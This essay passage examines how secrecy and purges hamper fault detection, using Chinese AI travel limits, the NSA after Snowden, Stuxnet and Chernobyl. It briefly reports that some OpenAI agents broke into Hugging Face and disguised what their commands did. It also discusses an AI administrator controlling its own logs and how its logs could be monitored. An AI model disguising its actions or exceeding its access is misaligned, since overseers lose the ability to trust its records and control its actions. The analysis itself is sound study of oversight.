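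Later that month Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarises the report and adds that officials plan to put more people on the list. The officials had become more worried after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing then ordered Meta to undo. 黃 (2026) writes in *怕都跑去美國？*, a summary for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that the limits are not a complete ban and that it is unclear whether they cover the families of everyone on the list. The regulations are public, but the information about passports and families comes from anonymous sources.

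A travel limit, unlike an arrest, lets an expert keep working. When DeepSeek collects its engineers' passports, it does not immediately reduce their number or what they know about its models. A ruler may therefore see travel limits as a way around the trade-off between loyalty and competence, since he can keep able people while making it harder for them to take what they know to anyone else.

These engineers lose contact with people who learned the work somewhere else. They can still read foreign papers and write to their authors. But papers seldom describe failed experiments or odd results the team never explained, and researchers usually hear about those over dinner at a conference. Li, a researcher at a school of international studies in Singapore, makes this point about unwritten knowledge in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026): "What stops moving is the tacit layer".

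A made-up example shows why this could matter. Suppose 20 engineers look after a system, and each has a 10% chance of noticing an ordinary fault. Together they have an 88% chance. Now suppose all 20 learned to test systems in the same way, so none of them can notice half of all faults. Their chance of catching the next fault drops to 44%. Hiring another engineer with the same training raises it by less than one percentage point, while a visitor who trained elsewhere and has a 10% chance of noticing any fault raises it by almost six.

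The limits may also make it harder to disagree. A researcher whose employer holds his passport, and whose children need a permit for a holiday, has more to lose by telling a powerful person that a system is faulty. But the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that people who can easily leave an organisation often do so instead of complaining, so researchers who can't leave might complain more. That seems more likely in a company than in a security service.

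### How isolated are they?

Chinese AI research does not look isolated so far. *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself* (2026) cites a Stanford University index in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 31% in 2023 to 2.7% in March 2026. The same article describes China as catching up with, if not overtaking, American laboratories in publications and citations. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States.

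These numbers mostly measure how good China is at building AI, and a country could be very good at that and still miss faults. But they also mean that an engineer in Hangzhou who wants a second opinion can ask thousands of able people without leaving China. Many of them work for competitors, who would be glad to find faults in his model.

Openness helps even more. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so a researcher in Toronto can look for faults in the models without meeting anyone who built them, and the builders can read what she finds. This is wider access than OpenAI gave its outside investigators, and it makes the travel limits fairly harmless for anything the companies publish.

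Foreigners could bring in outside opinions, and the Chinese government wants them to come. It has created a visa for scientists and offers generous grants. Few have accepted. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The United States has made it harder for its companies to hire from abroad, so autocracies are not alone in narrowing the range of people who work on their AI.

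A system that sorts intercepted messages for a security ministry would get little of this protection, because outsiders could test at most the published model it is built on. The engineers who could test the rest might be the ones whose passports are being held, and they could not legally describe an odd result to a friend at another company.

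## The US National Security Agency's plan to replace administrators after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish secret documents that Edward Snowden had copied from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Snowden was a contractor who had helped run the agency's computer networks. Two months later the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, said the agency would cut the number of administrators running those networks by about 90% and have software do much of their work. The case shows how a leak can push an agency to replace people who know its systems, although the software was not AI in today's sense and nobody had asked the administrators to watch for a misbehaving AI. Government auditors later checked what came of the plan.

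### How Snowden copied so much

A system administrator installs and repairs software, moves files and controls who can open them. Alexander told the House Intelligence Committee in June 2013 that administrators also set up "the auditing", meaning the records of who has done what on a network (*House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing*). So an administrator may control some of the evidence about his own conduct.

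Snowden didn't need an administrator's privileges to read most of what he took. In SBS's *Comment*, Lonny Anderson, the NSA's technology director, says that Snowden could read "the lion's share" because he had a top-secret clearance, as did thousands of other employees. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the intelligence agencies had concluded that they needed to share more information. The NSA therefore kept documents on an internal site where analysts could read and discuss them, as officials explained in NPR's *Officials* (2013). Snowden did need the privileges to take the documents out of the network, which an ordinary user could not have done.

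Snowden's duties also gave him cover. To guard against leaks, the NSA had him move especially sensitive documents to a more secure location, where it would tag them to track who read them.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) describes Snowden's methods. In July 2012 he began to copy documents in bulk with two common programs designed to download many files over a slow connection. He later searched colleagues' personal drives, and he persuaded several colleagues to give him their security credentials. Eventually he removed more than 1.5 million documents. The NSA's software did not flag the traffic, because moving large amounts of data was part of his job.

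One person did notice something. At some point in 2012 another administrator saw that Snowden's personal drive held far more than most people's, and asked him what he was doing. Snowden gave an answer that fitted his duties, and apparently that was the end of it. (The committee's staff did not interview his colleagues themselves. They spoke to officials who had read reports of such interviews.)

This administrator had one of the jobs that Alexander wanted to cut, so the plan would have removed most of the people in a position to ask such a question. But the question didn't stop Snowden. The committee concluded that fairly simple changes would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. One of these changes was software to detect malicious use of the downloading programs, and his explanation would have had no effect on such software.

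Snowden is a poor example of someone catching misbehaviour in the sense used here, because he objected to surveillance that the agency's leaders wanted. He says he told many officials about his concerns, but the committee found no evidence that he raised them with anyone responsible for oversight.

### Alexander's plan

Alexander announced the 90% cut at a conference in New York on August 8. The agency had already begun to reduce its administrators, but "not fast enough", he said, according to The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes* (2013). The agency had about 1,000 administrators, so the cut would have left about 100. When Alexander gave Congress the figure of 1,000 in June, he said that the NSA was still counting and that most of the administrators were contractors.

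He argued that the agency had been using people to transfer data and secure networks when machines were probably better at both. Automation would make the networks faster and easier to defend, and would give fewer people access to secrets. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the agency would move its data to a cloud system and make the cuts over the coming years. The NSA said that this work had begun before Snowden's leaks and had sped up because of them. Fear of leaks was therefore one of several motives, and a large company might have had the others, such as wanting faster networks.

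In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2013) doubted that any administrator thought 90% of his job could be automated. He argued that an agency with so much computing power would need thousands of trusted people to run it, and that some of them would become whistleblowers.

Alexander also wanted at least two people to be present before anyone could reach certain data, which made it harder to cut the number of administrators. Suppose the agency had 20 sites that each needed an administrator on duty at all hours. Covering one post around the clock takes about five full-time staff, allowing for holidays and illness, so the agency would need 100 administrators to keep one person on duty at each site. If nobody were allowed to work alone, it would need 200.

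By 2014 the agency was introducing a version of the rule that required an administrator to enter with a colleague, get the key to the equipment from someone else and call another person before changing the operating software. But Anderson told NPR's David Welna that having staff watch each other continuously would bring the agency "to its knees". Bill Binney, a former technical director at the NSA, preferred software that recorded every keystroke because, unlike a person, it wouldn't fall asleep. He had proposed this in the early 1990s, but he said the agency rejected it because its analysts didn't want to be monitored. An autocrat might be able to impose such software despite analysts' objections.

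### What the auditors found

Congress ordered an audit of the NSA's response to Snowden. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The agency had started 40 security measures after the leak, and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34. The auditors examined seven that they considered especially important.

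| Measure | Auditors' finding in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Design a new system of administration with graded levels of access | Effective |
| Count the administrators and withdraw access from users who didn't need it | Effective |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial |
| Make administrators prove their identity in two ways | Partial |
| Use software to monitor people with privileged access | Not effective |
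| Reduce the number of people with privileged access | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective |

Privileged access means more access than a person needs for normal work. Administrators and some other users have it. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the NSA did not know how many people had it before the leak. Staff had tracked these users by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it.

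In the summer of 2013 the agency withdrew privileged access from some users, apparently without a clear method for choosing them, and made them apply by email to get it back. It then reported that it had reduced the number of privileged users. The auditors objected that the agency had only established how many there were, and should have then cut the number from that starting point. The number rose steadily after people began to re-enrol. The government has blacked out the figures, so the size of the increase is not public.

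Much the same happened with the people approved to move data on removable media such as thumb drives. The agency's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014 the agency made everyone apply again. It got fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of the old total and counted the difference as a reduction. The number of approved people grew over the next year.

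These findings cast doubt on Anderson's 2013 claim that the NSA had cut privileged access by 30%. The claim may have been true for a few weeks while people were reapplying, but the agency could not produce the figures. Motherboard suspects that the NSA was hiding how many people had such access. Poor record-keeping under pressure would explain the missing figures equally well, and an NSA official told the auditors that the agency had cared more about acting than about assessing particular risks.

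A ruler could make the same mistake. He might order a purge and believe a report that fewer people now know the secret, although his officials never knew how many people knew it before the purge.

### Could the agency have managed with fewer people?

The NSA told the auditors that its systems, and "the knowledgeable people to administer" them, had to adapt as its missions changed from day to day. It also said that government policy had shifted from need-to-know towards sharing, and that it was doing most of the technical work on a computing system for all the intelligence agencies. These are plausible reasons for needing more privileged users, but an agency that had failed to carry out its plan would also give them. The auditors blamed the lack of a proper strategy.

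The evidence that the NSA depended on its administrators is fairly strong. The agency had just suffered an enormous leak, its director wanted to cut their number, and Congress had told the head of US intelligence to try to reduce the number of administrators with the most access. Yet after three years, more people had privileged access than when the re-enrolment began. However, the audit doesn't show that the NSA tried to run its networks with 100 administrators and found it impossible, or how many of the privileged users in 2016 were administrators.

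Cutting administrators is risky because when servers fail, someone has to understand them well enough to get them running again. In June 2012, for example, Snowden installed a software patch that was supposed to fix a weakness in some servers, but it crashed them, and several NSA sites lost access to the network.

The aftermath shows how hard it could be for an administrator to complain. A manager sent round a sarcastic email asking who had failed to test the patch. Snowden replied to everyone, accused the manager of finger-pointing and copied in a much more senior official. The NSA employee who managed his contract told him that no contractor should "call out or point fingers at any government manager", even if he disagreed with how the manager had handled an issue. The rebuke was partly about his manners and his going over people's heads. But most administrators were contractors, and a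 contractor who followed the rule against calling out managers would find it hard to report that a manager's favourite system was faulty.

Officials in a democracy can also want fewer people near their secrets. Alexander had good reason to, and he explained his plan in public. Because he worked in a democracy, others could check the results afterwards. Congress demanded the audit, and *The New York Times* obtained a declassified version by suing under the freedom of information law, as Kahn (2017) reports in *New York Times Publishes Declassified Report on Post-Snowden Reforms*. Without these checks, outsiders would probably still believe that the number of privileged users had fallen.

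### The leaks that followed

Three later cases suggest the measures left large gaps. Nghia Pho, a developer in the NSA's hacking unit, took secret material home from 2010 until March 2015, according to The Hacker News, so he continued doing so for almost two years after the reforms began. Russian hackers allegedly stole some of it from his home computer. Harold Martin, a contractor arrested in 2016, had been taking classified files for about two decades. Reality Winner, another contractor, leaked a report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election.

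In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered stolen NSA hacking tools for sale. The national security blog emptywheel's *18 USC 793e in the Time of Shadow Brokers and Donald Trump* (2022) argues that the tools came from what Pho and Martin had taken home, but also mentions a claim that there must have been at least one more source. DW notes that prosecutors never linked Martin to the group. Attackers later used the tools in two very damaging global cyberattacks.

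Cutting the number of administrators would not have stopped Pho, who wrote software, or Winner, who was a translator. Controls on removable media might have helped more. Emptywheel's *The Two Legitimacy Problems with the Nghia Pho Sentence* points out that a year after the authorities discovered what Pho was doing, Winner could still plug a thumb drive into a top-secret computer at the agency's headquarters. But nobody can count the leaks the measures prevented.

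The NSA also needed people to look after its monitoring software. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017) recommended that the agency identify every desktop computer on its network and test periodically whether its monitoring tool was reporting what users did. More than four years after Snowden's leaks, the agency and the auditors had not settled how to do this.

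### Could AI replace the administrators now?

The automation Alexander had in mind could do routine work, but people still had to handle whatever its designers had not foreseen. AI agents can now improvise. OpenAI's agents needed much of an administrator's technical skill to take over the company's package store and break into Hugging Face.

That is only indirect evidence that they could do the job. Breaking into a network is different from keeping one running for years, and people had to replace the package store after the agents overloaded it. But the skills overlap enough that the NSA's dependence on about 1,000 administrators is probably a poor guide to how many people a ruler would need today. He would still need technicians to replace broken disks and cables, but they wouldn't need to understand what the system does.

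An AI administrator would have the access that made Snowden dangerous, including control over the records of its own actions, even though it is unlikely to contact a newspaper. Some of OpenAI's agents have disguised what their commands did. If an AI administrator disguised its actions in a security system's logs, the few people left might not notice.

A ruler could reduce the danger from human administrators without getting rid of them. Alexander told Congress that the NSA kept its database of Americans' phone records in an area that required special certificates, and that he was not aware of Snowden ever getting in. A ruler could similarly let administrators run a machine without letting them read most of the data on it. This would work well for stopping leaks, and the administrators could still catch some technical faults. But they could not tell if the system began to ignore police reports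 that they were not allowed to open.

If the ruler preferred an AI administrator, he could send copies of its logs to a separate machine that the AI could not alter, and have two or three people read them. To understand the logs, those people would need to know much of what his old administrators knew, and he would have the same reasons to fear them.

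## Engineers blamed for sabotaged machines at Natanz

For two or three years, centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz kept breaking while the control room screens showed normal readings. A hidden computer program, now known as Stuxnet, was damaging the machines and falsifying the readings. David Sanger, a *New York Times* reporter who relied largely on officials he did not name, said in 2012 that Iran had dismissed engineers because it thought they were making mistakes. If he is right, Iran's secretive government removed some of the people best placed to diagnose the problem.

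### What the operators saw

A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs use. Iran's model, the IR-1, came from a stolen European design about 40 years old, and Iran never got it to run reliably. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency who put normal breakage as high as 10% a year. Iran coped by isolating each failing centrifuge and running the rest, so a few broken ones would not have alarmed anybody. An isolated centrifuge appeared on the control room's screens as a grey dot among green ones, and an official photograph of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 shows two grey dots.

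Stuxnet did its damage between 2007 and 2010, according to CISAC's *Stuxnet*, an account of the journalist Kim Zetter's talk at Stanford University. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the security consultant Ralph Langner (2013) describes two versions. The earlier one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, probably to make them wear out early. Meanwhile, the screens repeated a 21-second recording of normal readings. The 2009 version made the centrifuges spin a third too fast, or slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. Any screen that displayed their speed would have kept showing the last normal figure.

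During the pressure attack, alarm software would have received the same false readings as the operators. Iran would have gained almost nothing by tripling the control room staff or adding a second alarm program, because every person and program there depended on the same readings.

People in the centrifuge hall had better evidence. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up together if they had taken off their ear protection. Sanger said in the Fresh Air interview *'Obama's Secret Wars' Against America's Threats* (2012) that the Iranians at one point became so confused that they sent people into the hall to radio back whether the machines were spinning out of control.

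That check was sensible, but it could easily miss the sabotage. The later version acted about once a month, for 50 minutes at most, so a brief visit at a random moment had roughly a one in 900 chance of coinciding with it. To notice it, someone had to be in the hall much of the time and know what the hall normally sounded like.

### How good is the evidence that Iran fired people?

Sanger described Stuxnet as part of an American and Israeli operation that began under President Bush and continued under President Obama. Its designers varied the kind of failure between versions to keep the Iranians guessing. He said that as the centrifuges broke, Iran fired people and shut down many more machines than necessary while it looked for the cause. One official told him the aim was "to make them feel stupid". That October he said again, in NPR's *Cyberattacks Escalate Around The Globe* (2012), that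 Iran had "fired a lot of their engineers".

The Langner Group, Langner's consulting firm, found this believable. It had already concluded that Iran would have blamed many of the effects on operator error, that operators would have been "fired or worse", and that replacements might eventually have become hard to recruit. But the firm inferred this from how the program worked and had no report from inside the plant.

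At least one of Sanger's sources was very senior. The Anchorage Daily News' *Retired US general charged with lying in Stuxnet leak case* (2016) reported that General James Cartwright, who had helped present the plan to Bush, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to the FBI during a leak investigation. The charge in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. James E. Cartwright* was that he had falsely denied being the source of any of the quotations and statements from Sanger's book that investigators showed him. But nothing public connects him with the claim about dismissals, and American officials could have known about staffing at Natanz only through intelligence. They also had a reason to believe any report of dismissals, since dismissals would have meant that the plan was working.

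Other parts of Sanger's account have problems. He said a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz on an engineer's laptop, which Langner considers technically impossible. Sanger also said that a version sent after the escape, in the summer of 2010, destroyed just under 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running. The Institute for Science and International Security places a major breakdown at the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010, which fits badly with that order of events. These problems don't concern the dismissals, but they are reasons to be careful with what the officials told him.

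Iranian officials talked publicly about spies rather than incompetent engineers. In early October 2010 the intelligence minister, Heidar Moslehi, announced the arrest of several "nuclear spies" but gave no details, and it was unclear whether the arrests were related to Stuxnet, according to the Associated Press' *Intelligence chief says Iran able to fight computer worm* (2010). A week later Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, admitted that spies had been in the programme. According to Daragahi's *Iran acknowledges Western spies got inside its nuclear program* (2010), he said that staff no longer had easy access to information and that the security department now interviewed them regularly. He also said the agency had improved engineers' "privileges" to make jobs abroad less tempting.

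On November 29 Ahmadinejad acknowledged that enemies had used software to cause problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says nuclear sites affected by Stuxnet virus*. None of these reported remarks mentions engineers dismissed for poor work. Iran probably did dismiss some, since such dismissals would fit both the sabotage and the country's evident suspicion of its staff, but outsiders can't say how many, or whether they would have lost their jobs anyway.

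### How a company in Belarus found the program

Ahmadinejad's claim that "our experts discovered" the sabotage is partly true. The discovery began with an Iranian computer security specialist whose customer's machines kept crashing. He worked with VirusBlokAda, a small anti-virus company in Belarus, where his friend Sergey Ulasen was a team leader. Ulasen told Kaspersky the story in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (2011), but he does not identify the customer or connect it with the enrichment plant.

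Ulasen also suspected an innocent cause at first, either a badly configured copy of Windows or a conflict between two applications. He dropped that idea when he learned that many of the customer's computers were crashing in the same way, including some with a fresh copy of Windows and no unnecessary software. He spent part of a friend's wedding on the phone to Iran, and the following Monday he and his colleagues got remote access to an infected machine and found the program.

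They first told Microsoft and another affected company privately, but got no proper response, so Ulasen published some details on his company's website and a popular security forum. Brian Krebs, a well-known security journalist, reported the story, and another researcher, Frank Boldewin, noticed that the program targeted Siemens industrial control systems. Others then suggested a link with Iran's nuclear programme. Ulasen knew about Windows but not centrifuges, and publishing let people who understood the other parts continue the investigation. None of them needed permission from Natanz, just as Hugging Face didn't need OpenAI's permission to announce its break-in in 2026.

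Hardly anyone in Iran would talk about Stuxnet. Officials did not respond to Ulasen's company, and his friend asked him never to identify him. That autumn, Salehi said his agency's staff and managers had all concluded that they should "resolve our problems among ourselves", according to Ynetnews' *Iran acknowledges espionage at nuclear facilities*. Someone who was then on Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team had run no tests of its own in 2010 and was following what foreigners published. Langner thinks anyone at Natanz who had analysed the traffic between an infected monitoring computer and the machine controllers would have realised within hours that something was wrong.

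Openness alone was not enough, however. In 2007 somebody submitted the earlier version to Virustotal, a shared service for checking suspicious files, but no anti-virus company understood what it was. Langner doubts anybody would ever have recognised it if the later version had not been so much easier to spot.

### Why the blame falls on the staff

Suppose the manager of a similar plant sees a run of failures and considers three causes. He puts the chance of bad parts at 50%, poor assembly by his staff at 30% and faulty control software at 20%. Then he looks at the screens, and the readings are normal. Bad parts and poor assembly would not affect the readings, but he believes a software fault would show up in them 95% of the time. So he lowers the chance of a software fault from 20% to about 1%. He replaces the parts, the failures continue, and he is now 97% sure that his staff are to blame.

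He was wrong to trust the screens, because they depended on the software he was trying to assess. If he had realised that a software fault could falsify the readings, he would have learned nothing about the software from normal readings. After replacing the parts, he would have been 60% sure that the staff were at fault, which is a good reason to investigate them but not to dismiss them.

A manager at Natanz might well have started with an estimate higher than 30% that the staff were at fault. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had supplied the centrifuge design, wrote that running these machines took extreme expertise and that the Iranians had made no progress in 15 years. Pakistan had gone from nothing to producing enriched uranium in about two years, while Iran took more than ten.

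Dismissing people can also appear to work. If a fault occurs about once a month, a manager who dismisses an engineer the morning after will usually see several weeks without a failure, and may take this as proof that he chose the right person. When the failures return, he could conclude that the engineer was innocent, but a suspicious manager may decide instead that the engineer had accomplices, in which case no later failure would clear anyone.

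Chance will also produce suspects. Suppose four crews divide the shifts equally and the machines fail badly once a month at random times. In about one year in five, some crew will happen to be on duty for at least half of the failures, and its members will look guilty. They will also have seen more of the failures than anyone else, so they are the people most likely to notice that the machines slowed down together each time, or that the sound in the hall did not match the screens.

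The same thing could happen when the head of state's security system ignores the police report that clears the colonel. When the colonel's commander complains, the head of state asks the system which reports it received, and the police report isn't on the list. It looks as if an analyst held it back. She insists that she sent it, but a disloyal analyst would say the same, so he dismisses the only person in the building who knew that the system had received the report.

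He could easily check by asking the police what they had sent and to whom. This would be like sending someone into the centrifuge hall, and the police would not need to learn how the system works. He could also suspend the analyst for a few months instead of dismissing her. If reports kept disappearing while she was away, he would have some evidence that she was innocent, and she would still be available to explain what she had seen. But he would have to be willing to believe the system was at fault.

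### Real spies and a deliberate attack

Iran was right to suspect people. Sanger said that either a spy or an unwitting engineer brought in the first software to enter Natanz, which mapped the plant's computers. It was also reasonable to suspect bad parts, because foreign agencies had already sabotaged the nuclear programme by supplying it with doctored equipment, according to Langner. In the summer of 2010 Shahram Amiri, a nuclear scientist whom the United States described as a defector, returned to Iran in unclear circumstances. In October 2013 Salehi announced that Iran had caught four people "red-handed" sabotaging a nuclear facility, Radio Zamaneh reported, though he seems to have offered no public evidence. A ruler with real traitors on his staff will find a false accusation easier to believe, and an enemy who knows this can use it against him.

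Stuxnet was also a deliberate attack, and its designers studied the plant and chose failures that would resemble ordinary breakage. Most faults in an AI system would not be disguised this way, so they might be easier to trace. The closest parallel is an AI that conceals what it does, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they disguised the effects of their commands. An AI system could also produce misleading records by accident, if it wrote them itself and left out whatever it had ignored.

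The case is weaker evidence about fear of leaks. If Sanger is right, Iran dismissed its engineers for suspected incompetence, not for suspected leaking. Salehi did restrict information to stop leaks, but he announced this some months after Ulasen had published, so the restrictions may not have contributed to the earlier failure to find the cause. The engineers might not have found it even if they had all kept their jobs. Langner expects that experienced control engineers would eventually have detected the later version, but only if something had first made them suspicious about the speed of the centrifuges.

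Iran eventually learned of the sabotage because copies of the program had reached computers outside Natanz, where foreigners could analyze them. The reported dismissals became public because people connected with the operation talked to a journalist. If a ruler's own AI system had a fault, there might be no copies of the system abroad to analyze, and there would be no foreign officials who had planned the fault and wanted credit for it.

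## A reactor defect kept from the operators at Chernobyl

At Natanz, nobody in the plant seems to have known why the centrifuges were failing. At the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, some people knew about a dangerous defect in the reactor, but the operators did not. On April 26, 1986, an operator in Unit 4 pressed the emergency shutdown button, which lowered the control rods, and within seconds a surge of power destroyed the reactor. More than two years earlier, the institute that designed the reactor had written to the plant's director that lowering the rods could at first add power.

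Most of the evidence comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the group of safety experts who wrote it for the International Atomic Energy Agency. It reprints two Soviet reports from 1991. One, by a commission set up by the nuclear regulator, blamed the designers heavily. The other was by a group that included the heads of the two institutes responsible for the reactor, who had strong reason to defend the design but also named the rods and the effect of steam as main causes.

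### How a shutdown could add power

When uranium atoms split in a reactor, they release neutrons, which split more atoms. The RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, used graphite to slow the neutrons so that they would split more uranium, and water to carry away the heat. Water also absorbs some neutrons, but steam absorbs far fewer. So when water in the core boiled, the reaction could speed up, which made more heat and more steam. Other effects outweighed this one in normal operation, but not in the state the reactor had reached on the night of the accident.

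The designers had calculated that if the core lost its water, the reaction would speed up at first and then stop by itself. They expected the effect to peak at twice the level at which a chain reaction grows too fast for control rods to follow. Calculations from 1980 onward put the effect at five times that level and showed that the reaction would not stop by itself.

Operators controlled the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. Most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator raised a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came down again, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction sped up at the bottom of the core before the absorbing part arrived. The rods moved at 40 centimetres a second, so pushing out the water took about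 three seconds, and lowering a rod all the way took 18 seconds.

This did little harm as long as plenty of other rods were already partly lowered, because those slowed the reaction at once. Engineers measured this with the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of fully lowered rods that would absorb as much as all the rods in the core. Calculations made after the accident showed that an emergency shutdown slowed the reaction strongly with a margin of about 30 rods, but had only a weak effect in the first six seconds with a margin of 15. With a margin of seven, the shutdown sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

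On April 25 the staff began reducing the reactor's power to test whether a turbine spinning down after a power cut could keep the cooling pumps running. The Kiev grid controller needed the electricity and delayed them by about nine hours. Later the reactor's power dropped almost to zero, and they could raise it only to 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, so they raised more control rods to keep the reactor running.

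| Time | Margin, in rods | Rule in the operating manual |
|---|---|---|
| April 25, 01:06 | 31 | At least 26 to 30 at full power |
| April 25, 07:10 | 13.2 | Shut down at once at 15 |
| April 25, 15:20 | 16.8 | Chief engineer's permission needed below 26 |
| April 25, 23:10 | 26 | Chief engineer's permission needed below 26 |
| April 26, 01:22 | 6 to 8 | Shut down at once at 15 |

Nobody in the control room knew the last of these figures, which specialists at another plant worked out from a magnetic tape after the accident. The computer that calculated the margin was 50 metres away and took 10 to 15 minutes. The figure of 13.2 was doubtful because the program had left out 12 of the rods, as an engineer noted in the log that day.

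The operator pressed the button at 01:23:40, for reasons nobody has established. Alarms for excessive power came on three seconds later. The IAEA considers the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" but isn't certain what started the surge. In 1991 the designers' group described three computer models. Power rose after the rods began to move in all three, but none reproduced the alarms at three seconds.

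### Who knew before the accident

An earlier accident could have served as a warning. On November 30, 1975, a fuel channel failed in the first RBMK, near Leningrad, and the plant released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But the following May, the ministry in charge of the design set up a group to work on the reactor's safety. The Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's physics, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. The regulator's commission concluded from the group's recommendations that the group understood the design was at fault. The people who ran the other RBMK plants never learned this, or that the Leningrad staff had been working with a margin well below 15 rods before the accident, as the Chernobyl staff would in 1986.

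Engineers measured the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They also measured it in Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. On December 23 the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown after a reduction in power could speed up the reaction, and that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed better rods and, until those were ready, a limit on how many rods operators could raise fully. The regulator's commission thought these proposals might have prevented the accident.

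The design institute wrote its own letter on February 2, 1984. Forgotten Chernobyl, a website on the history of the plant, has published a translation. The site attributes it to operators at Ignalina, but the letter carries the institute's code and the signature of Y. M. Cherkashov, the deputy head. He sent it to eight people, including a department head at the Kurchatov Institute and the directors of the Chernobyl, Kursk, Smolensk and Ignalina plants.

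Cherkashov called the effect "a known phenomenon" and wrote that decisions on it had already been made. A busy plant director could easily have found this reassuring. Lowering 24 emergency rods had added only about 3% of the reactivity that makes a chain reaction uncontrollable. When engineers dropped all the rods together, they saw no increase, because some of the rods were already partly lowered. Cherkashov did not work out what would happen if hardly any rods were partly lowered beforehand.

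He proposed that operators should fully raise no more than 150 of the reactor's rods (Unit 4 had 211) and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. Nobody imposed this limit, and the IAEA's experts thought the matter had apparently been forgotten. The limit might not have been enough anyway, because an operator could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods, according to the regulator's commission.

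In 1977 the designers had proposed a remedy in which an emergency signal would also push shorter rods into the core from below, but most RBMK plants, including Unit 4, never adopted it. Less than six weeks after the accident, the authorities announced a plan that included keeping more rods in the core and adding fixed absorbers.

### What the manuals left out

The manual required the operators to shut the reactor down at a margin of 15 rods, a rule that would have protected them. But it described the margin as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core, and did not mention that the emergency shutdown might not work with too few rods in the core. It also left the margin off its list of important quantities to control at every power level. No alarm warned of a low margin, and no automatic system shut the reactor down in response. There was no minimum power for steady operation, although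 the designers had not studied how the reactor behaved below half power.

The operators had been "accustomed" to thinking of the margin as a matter of controlling the reactor, when it also determined whether the emergency shutdown worked. The World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* adds that they seemed to believe any arrangement of the rods was safe as long as the margin stayed above 15.

Need-to-know can easily produce rules of this kind, because people can follow a rule without knowing the reason for it. But they will then struggle to judge what will happen if they break it. Suppose the developer of the head of state's security system tells the analysts never to ask for more than 50 names, but doesn't explain that beyond 50 the system stops reading new police reports. During a week of coup rumours, the analysts may well ask for 200.

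It is less certain that an explanation would have prevented the Chernobyl accident. The regulator's commission thought the operators might not have accepted the job of protecting the reactor if they had understood the danger. But they were tired of delays and were improvising a test that had already gone wrong. They also could not see the margin on any screen, so they would have needed an instrument as well as an explanation.

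### How the experts revised the blame

In August 1986 Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the main cause of the accident was an "extremely improbable combination" of violations by the operators. They described the effect of steam but not the defect in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet account plausible and largely repeated it in the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which they prepared with the Soviet team.

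After the reactor exploded, outsiders independently worked out the rod effect from partial data. Some Western analysts could not reproduce the published power surge with steam alone, so they looked for another mechanism and suggested the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, spokesmen for the Western nuclear industry also endorsed the initial Soviet emphasis on human error, because they wanted to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries.

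In 1992 the IAEA's advisers withdrew several of the charges against the operators. No rule had forbidden them to run the reactor below 700 megawatts or to use all eight main pumps at once. The chief engineer had authorised them to disconnect the emergency cooling system, and disconnecting it did not affect the accident. They had followed normal procedure in blocking a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbines stopped.

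The advisers still held the operators responsible for letting the margin fall too low and for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in the wrong condition, actions they called "most ill judged". Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for it, thought even the revised account was inaccurate. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Dyatlov, 1995), he rejected its claim that the high flow of water made boiling begin at the bottom of the core. He had an interest in clearing his name, but he had been right that the first report blamed the operators for breaking rules that didn't exist.

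### How much of the failure was due to secrecy?

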